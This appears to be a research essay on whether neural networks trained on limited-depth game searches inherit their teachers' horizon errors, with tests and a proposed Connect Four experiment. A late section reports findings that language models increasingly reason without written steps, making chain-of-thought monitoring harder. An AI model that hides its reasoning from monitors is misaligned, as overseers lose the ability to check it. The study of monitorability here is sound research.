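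The models may also have trouble carrying values back through a tree, since minimax would require them to compare results scattered through a long text. Chen and colleagues suggest that transformers may not do this reliably. Giving a model the correct positions and scores for every line would help separate this problem from inaccurate simulation. If the model still chose myopically, simulation errors could not be the whole explanation.

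Models may also plan ahead without writing the plan down. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) looked for such plans by trying to predict later reasoning and answers from a model's internal values. It found mostly short-range planning. Internal values from early in the reasoning sometimes roughly indicated the answer, but less accurately than asking the model to answer directly. These results make hidden long-range planning in four-in-a-row less likely but don't rule it out, because the tests did not use that game.

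### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full four-in-a-row analysis on the stronger models of 2026. The closest later study is *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which extracted search trees from reasoning about life-and-death problems in Go, where a player must find the move that saves or kills a group of stones.

| Model | Average maximum depth, easy problems | Easy problems solved |
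|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.5 | 17.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 4.8 | 27.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.9 | 65.0% |

These depths are greater than those in four-in-a-row, where no model averaged more than 3.48. Go problems may require more reading, and the trees in TsuGO also end with a verdict on each line, which may count as an extra level. Newer models don't explain the difference, because both studies included the same version of DeepSeek-R1.

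Gemini had the most correct answers and the shallowest trees, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that depth did not predict success. However, its trees come from summaries of its reasoning, which may leave out deeper moves. On breadth, by contrast, Bai and colleagues found that the stronger models concentrated on fewer candidates and followed them further. They also found that success depended more on spending effort on the right branch than on the tree's width or depth. They did not test whether a model's answer depended on the lines it had written.

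## How to detect an inherited error

When a student and its teacher make the same mistake, the student may have copied it, or the position may be hard for both. To rule out the second explanation, a test has to show that the student errs more often in positions its teacher got wrong than in equally hard positions its teacher got right. If another student is trained on a deeper search, its errors should also move to the positions that the deeper search gets wrong.

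In a loop such as AlphaZero's, the network guides the next search, so an error they share may have started in either one. This problem doesn't arise when the teacher never changes.

### A two-by-two test

The numbers in this example are invented. A network trains on the moves that a 4-ply search chooses in millions of positions. The test uses 2,000 other positions for which a solver supplies the correct moves. The search is wrong in 1,000 of them and right in the rest.

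The two groups should be equally hard for a network to learn. Researchers can match them for difficulty by training several control networks of the same design on correct moves, then choosing groups in which these networks fail equally often. Matching the groups by decision depth would not work, because a 4-ply search gets nearly all the shallow positions right.

| 4-ply search | Its student is wrong | Its student is right |
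|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 600 | 400 |
| Right | 200 | 800 |

The student fails in 60 per cent of the positions that its teacher got wrong and in 20 per cent of the others. But the first group may be harder in some way that the control networks did not reveal. To check this, a second student trains on the same positions with moves chosen by an 8-ply search, which is right in all 2,000 test positions. The rows still group the test positions by whether the 4-ply search got them right.

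| 4-ply search | 8-ply student is wrong | 8-ply student is right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 220 | 780 |
| Right | 190 | 810 |

The gap between the groups shrinks from 40 percentage points to 3, and the remaining gap could be chance. Changing the teacher removed 380 errors from the first row and 10 from the second, so we can attribute about 370 of the 600 shared errors to the 4-ply teacher. If the second student had also failed 600 times in the first row, hidden difficulty would be the better explanation.

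Choosing the same wrong move as the teacher is stronger evidence of an inherited error than failing in the same position. With six wrong moves available, a student that picked one at random would match its teacher about one time in six. A match in 540 of the 600 shared errors would suggest copying, unless the 8-ply student also favours those moves when it errs, because students are prone to some wrong moves whichever teacher they learn from.

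The trapped-queen example shows how errors should change with search depth. Each pawn check delays the loss of the queen by two plies, so a 4-ply search wastes pawns if at least two checks are available, and an 8-ply search only if at least four are. Students that copied these searches exactly would have the same thresholds.

However, a student may learn a broader habit, such as giving check whenever its queen is trapped. It would also make mistakes when only one check is available, where its 4-ply teacher chooses correctly. These would appear in the table as errors the teacher did not make, even though the teacher's choices caused them. Comparing the students' error rates with one, two, three and four checks available would reveal the habit.

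### Sorting errors by decision depth

With an oracle, researchers can also sort a student's errors by decision depth. If the student inherited its teacher's search horizon, its error rate should rise sharply beyond depth 4 for a 4-ply teacher and beyond depth 8 for an 8-ply teacher. Leela's policy did not fit this pattern in chess endgames, where it failed even in some positions a few plies from a win.

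A rise in errors at the right depth does not prove that the network inherited them, because deep positions may be harder for any network or rarer in its training data. The control networks show how large a rise to expect without a limited teacher. Researchers also need to count the training positions at each depth.

This method misses errors that do not depend on depth, such as treating a fortress as a win. It can also misplace the rise, because decision depth in a tablebase usually overstates how deep a search must go.

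### Comparing choices at increasing depths

Most positions in full-size chess and Go have no oracle, but a much deeper search can serve as an imperfect substitute. *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge* (Biswas and Regan, 2015) recorded Stockfish's score for every move at each depth from 1 to 19. A move "swings down" if it looks good at low depths and clearly worse at depth 19, as a trap does. It "swings up" if it looks poor at first and turns out to be best, like a sacrifice that gains an advantage much later.

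To calculate a move's swing, they take its shortfall at each depth, meaning how far it scores below the best move at that depth. They subtract its shortfall at the greatest depth and add up the differences:

swing = Σ (shortfall at depth d − shortfall at greatest depth)

In the trapped-queen position with two checks, the first pawn check has no shortfall at depths 1 to 5, but at depth 6 it is two pawns worse than the quiet move. If the search ends there, the swing is 5 × (0 − 2) = −10. Biswas and Regan give differences less weight when one side is far ahead, which would shrink the swing to about −0.9.

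Large swings make the best move harder for people to find. Players rated about 2700 found it 72 per cent of the time when its swing was below 1, but only 29 per cent of the time when its swing was between 4 and 5. For players rated about 2200, the figures were 62 and 21 per cent.

A related measure, the depth of satisficing, uses only mistakes. It is the last depth before the search exposes the mistake. *Depth of Satisficing* (Regan, 2015) gives an example from the 2008 world championship match, in which Vladimir Kramnik captured a pawn with his knight. Stockfish rates the capture as good at depths 9 to 14, but at depth 15 it finds the knight sacrifice with which Viswanathan Anand won five moves later, so the depth of satisficing is 14. Across more than a million moves from tournament games, the typical depth rose steadily with the players' ratings, from near zero for novices to barely above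 10 for the best players.

Researchers could apply this measure to a student by running its teacher's search on each of the student's mistakes at successive depths. Mistakes inherited from a 4-ply search should look best at depth 4 and worse at some greater depth. Those inherited from an 8-ply search should still look best at depth 8.

Testing one student is not enough to detect an inherited error, as the results from human players show. People do not learn chess by copying a fixed-depth search, yet their mistakes have a typical depth, which is shallower for weaker players. A weak student could therefore appear to have learned from a shallow search when it did not. The test needs to compare students of similar strength whose teachers searched to different depths.

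Estimating a single search depth from a player's moves is also unreliable. When Regan tried this, the fitting procedure found many competing solutions, and the estimated depth often drifted towards zero regardless of the player's skill.

Biswas and Regan's difficulty score could help match test positions. It is based on both how much the ranking of the moves changes as the search deepens and the depth by which half of the total swing has occurred. Players rated about 2700 found the best move in 91 per cent of the easiest positions and 40 per cent of the hardest. But the score depends on depth, so matching positions by it could remove part of the effect the test is meant to detect.

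Researchers may also want to know how serious each error is. *Science of Chess*, a Chess.com article, describes a simple method from Russek and colleagues (2025). Stockfish chooses one move at depth 1 and another at depth 15, and the deeper search then scores both. The same comparison at depths 4 and 16, for example, would show how much each of a 4-ply teacher's errors weakens its position, and whether students copy serious errors as readily as trivial ones.

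A deep search still makes errors. If it misevaluates a fortress at every depth, the wrong move's score never swings, and the method doesn't detect the error. Results cached from earlier positions can also affect the scores, so Biswas and Regan started each position with an empty cache.

### Finding positions where the student fails

These tests need suitable positions, which ordinary games may not contain. An opponent trained to beat the student can find failures that nobody thought to look for, as happened with the ring attacks on KataGo. But it finds only weaknesses it can reach and exploit. To learn where those weaknesses came from, researchers would still have to run the teacher's search on the positions where the student went wrong, and test the same opponent against students trained on deeper searches.

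Go-Exploit, the method that starts many self-play games from an archive, is another source of test positions. In one version, Trudeau and Bowling archived positions that the search had examined, including some that no game had reached. These unreached positions are useful tests because a wrong value there can mislead the search without directly affecting a game's result.

AlphaZero's games cover late positions poorly. In Connect Four, the number of different positions that AlphaZero visited at each depth declined gradually later in the game, and the trend changed abruptly at move 10, when AlphaZero stopped choosing moves at random. Go-Exploit visited more late positions and learned more accurate values. On positions that the search had examined, AlphaZero's average squared error was 0.161 in Connect Four and 0.244 in 9x9 Go. The four versions of Go-Exploit had errors between 0.108 and 0.136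 in Connect Four, and between 0.165 and 0.179 in Go.

Trudeau and Bowling obtained these figures by comparing each program's values with the results of games it played against itself, so the figures do not measure errors against perfect play. Such results can confirm a misjudgement that both sides share.

Researchers could use Go-Exploit to test for inheritance by training one student on games from the normal starting position and another on games from archived positions, with the same search limit for both. Errors that disappear in the second student probably came from a lack of experience. The rest could come from the search or the network's design, and changing the search limit would help separate those causes. However, Go-Exploit completes about twice as many games per training step, so the second student would learn from more independent results as well as more varied positions.

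### Looking for lookahead inside the network

Researchers can also examine how a network computes its move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a policy network from Leela Chess Zero that had been trained on searches by an earlier network. The policy network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares.

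In one of their puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its internal values for h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board that strongly affected the network's choice. They then ran the network on the original board, but replaced its internal values for one square with those from the changed board.

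Across the puzzles, the third move's destination, such as h4, was unusually important. Replacing its values in layer 10 lowered the correct move's log odds, on average, by as much as a drop in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Excluding the first move's destination and the square the researchers had changed, the most influential remaining square had less than a third of that effect.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that carries information from the destination of the third move back to that of the first. They set one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a drop from 50 to 18 per cent. They also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the third move from the network's internal values. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for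 a probe trained on a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. However, the researchers kept only 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles. Leela solved every puzzle they kept, and a weaker network solved none of them. The researchers also followed only one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines. How it looks ahead varies greatly between positions, so there may be no single horizon to compare with its teacher's.

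*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applied Jenner and colleagues' tests to 8,648 puzzles that the same network failed, although one of its inner layers had ranked the correct move first. The lookahead still worked in these puzzles, with probes predicting the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In 97 per cent of the failures, the value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

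The later layers had shifted the choice towards safer moves. When the researchers adjusted the internal values so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the network's choice, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles. The adjustment also made it fail some puzzles that it had previously solved.

Finding lookahead in a network therefore does not reveal its blind spots, because the network can compute a winning line and still output a different move. It also does not show where an error came from. The preference for safe moves could have come from the teacher's choices in other positions or from the network generalising too broadly, and the internal values could look the same either way. Repeating the tests on students of different teachers would provide the missing comparison.

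### Where AlphaZero and Stockfish differ

A network can also learn something useful from a search limit. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained a probe to predict Stockfish 8's evaluation from AlphaZero's internal values. The probe accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in Stockfish's scores. They then examined the 0.05 per cent of test positions with the largest prediction errors.

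In 12 of these positions, the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score. Black's queen could be captured in all 12, often midway through a queen exchange. McGrath and colleagues attribute the difference to how the engines search. Stockfish follows exchanges further before it scores a position, whereas AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through one, so AlphaZero's network has to account for the coming capture and Stockfish's evaluation function does not.

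This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing either search. They also compared Stockfish's score with the probe's prediction, which is not the same as AlphaZero's own value for the position.

Looking for positions where a student and its teacher disagree would miss inherited errors, because the two agree when the student has copied an error. An oracle or a much deeper search has to supply the correct answer.

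### Reasoning that language models do not write down

Researchers can read a language model's written reasoning, or delete parts of it and see whether the answer changes. Neither method reveals steps that the model did not write down.

This limitation is becoming more serious. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The institute tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

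The trend will probably continue. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low et al., 2026) found that models get better at reasoning without written steps as their underlying ability to predict text improves.

Suppose a model trained on tree searches fails to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, and its written reasoning doesn't include dividing 8 by 3. It may have rejected the step without writing it down, or never considered it. If the model's probabilities are available, researchers can avoid this uncertainty by measuring the probability it gives to the step.

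Researchers could train one copy of the model on searches that keep five candidates and another on searches that keep many more, then look at correct steps that the narrow search pruned and the wide search kept. If training makes those steps less likely only in the first copy, and this doesn't happen to other correct steps that were equally likely before training, the first copy has probably inherited the pruning.

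### A decisive experiment

Connect Four would suit a full test because solvers give exact answers and short searches take little compute. The game can also produce horizon errors. A player who threatens to complete a line of four forces the opponent to block, which delays other events by two plies, much as a pawn check does in chess. Using up a threat this way can turn a draw into a loss.

The teacher would be a fixed-depth search with a simple formula that never changes, such as a count of the lines that each side can still complete. Researchers would train four kinds of student on the same positions:

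| Student | Move it learns in each position |
|---|---|
| 4-ply | The 4-ply search's choice |
| 8-ply | The 8-ply search's choice |
| Corrected | The 4-ply search's choice, or the solver's move if that choice is wrong |
| Scrambled | The 4-ply search's choice, or a random wrong move if that choice is wrong |

The corrected student shows which errors arise without any wrong training moves. The scrambled student has as many wrong training moves as the 4-ply student, but they follow no consistent pattern. All four students would have the same network design and amount of training, and the researchers would repeat each run several times with different random starting weights.

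The test should include only positions where the choice of move changes the outcome of the game. Neither these positions nor their mirror images should appear in the training data. Researchers would use one set of corrected students to match the positions for difficulty and a separate set for the final comparison. Otherwise, the same chance failures could affect both the choice of positions and the comparison.

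If students inherit horizon errors, the 4-ply student should fail most often where the 4-ply search fails, and usually choose the same wrong move. The corrected and 8-ply students should do better in positions that the 4-ply search gets wrong and the 8-ply search gets right. If the 4-ply and corrected students fail equally often, the failures more likely come from the network's design or the range of training positions. If the scrambled student does as badly as the 4-ply student, wrong training moves are harmful even when they follow no consistent pattern.

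A second stage would test whether inherited errors last. Researchers would run expert iteration from the 4-ply student, with the search still limited to 4 plies. One version would replace the formula with a value network trained on game results, while the other would keep the formula. After each round, researchers would count how many of the original errors remained in the raw policy.

If the errors disappear only with the value network, learning from results corrects them. If they persist in both versions, the researchers could repeat the run and start some games from the positions where the student fails. An error that then disappears probably lasted because self-play avoided those positions. If it persists, they could increase the search to 8 plies with the same starting positions to test whether the search limit is preserving it.
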